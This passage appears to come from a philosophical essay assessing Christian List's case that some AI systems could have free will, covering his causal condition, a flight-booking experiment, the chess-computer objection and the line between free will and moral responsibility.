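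An incompatibilist will answer that the woman is in fact in one of the two states and so has only one future. List's sense of "possible" is also easy to satisfy, since the printout of the deterministic doubling rule is open in the same way. List can accept this because nobody needs to treat the doubling rule as an agent to explain it, but his second condition then depends heavily on his first.

His condition about causes is the easiest to connect with measurement. A state makes a difference to an action if the action would not have happened without the state, and would still have happened with it in slightly different circumstances. Suppose an AI system's goal is to book the cheapest flight to Rome. A researcher could change the goal to the shortest flight and see whether the system books a different one. She could then restore the original goal, change the wording of the request or run the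 program on different hardware, and see whether it still books the cheapest. If the booking changes with the goal but not with the wording or hardware, the goal explains it better than any particular pattern of voltages does.

List concludes that some AI systems could have free will, at least in this pragmatic sense. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (2025) instead treats agency as a major difference between living and inert things, and says that organisms generate their own rules. The flight experiment would not settle this disagreement, because it shows what the goal does but not where it came from.

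One objection is that a useful description can still be false. Astronomers predicted the positions of planets for more than a thousand years by wrongly assuming that planets moved on small circles carried around by larger ones. List replies that the objection confuses levels of description. Electricity flows through a computer, but the computer also runs software, and no engineer could do without the software level or would call it a mere heuristic.

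List's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that mechanisms leave no room for agency. It is less convincing as a test for which systems are agents, because List has to specify who cannot do without describing a system as an agent. He argues that a chess computer lacks free will because one could instead describe it as a rule mapping each board position to the next. But there are more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions, so nobody could write out the rule position by position, and a shorter version would probably include the program's way of scoring moves, which looks like a goal. List acknowledges this possible objection in a footnote. If a description that is possible only in principle rules out free will, a complete physical description of a human brain might rule it out too. If only practical descriptions count, a system could lose its free will because faster computers made such a description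 practical.

List separates free will, which he treats as a matter of description and explanation, from moral responsibility, which he says is partly normative. A responsible agent must also be capable of moral thought, and he doubts that other animals are. Separating the two partly answers the worry that free will is an evaluative concept. But anyone who defines free will by what praise and blame require must still make an evaluative judgment about how much control is enough.

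Laws about children show why more data would not settle whether someone deserves punishment. The age of criminal responsibility is 10 in England and 14 in Germany, though nobody thinks German children develop self-control four years later. Psychologists can measure how self-control grows between those ages, and legislators should consider the results. But two legislators could accept all the measurements and still disagree about whether a 12-year-old who sets fire to a school deserves punishment.
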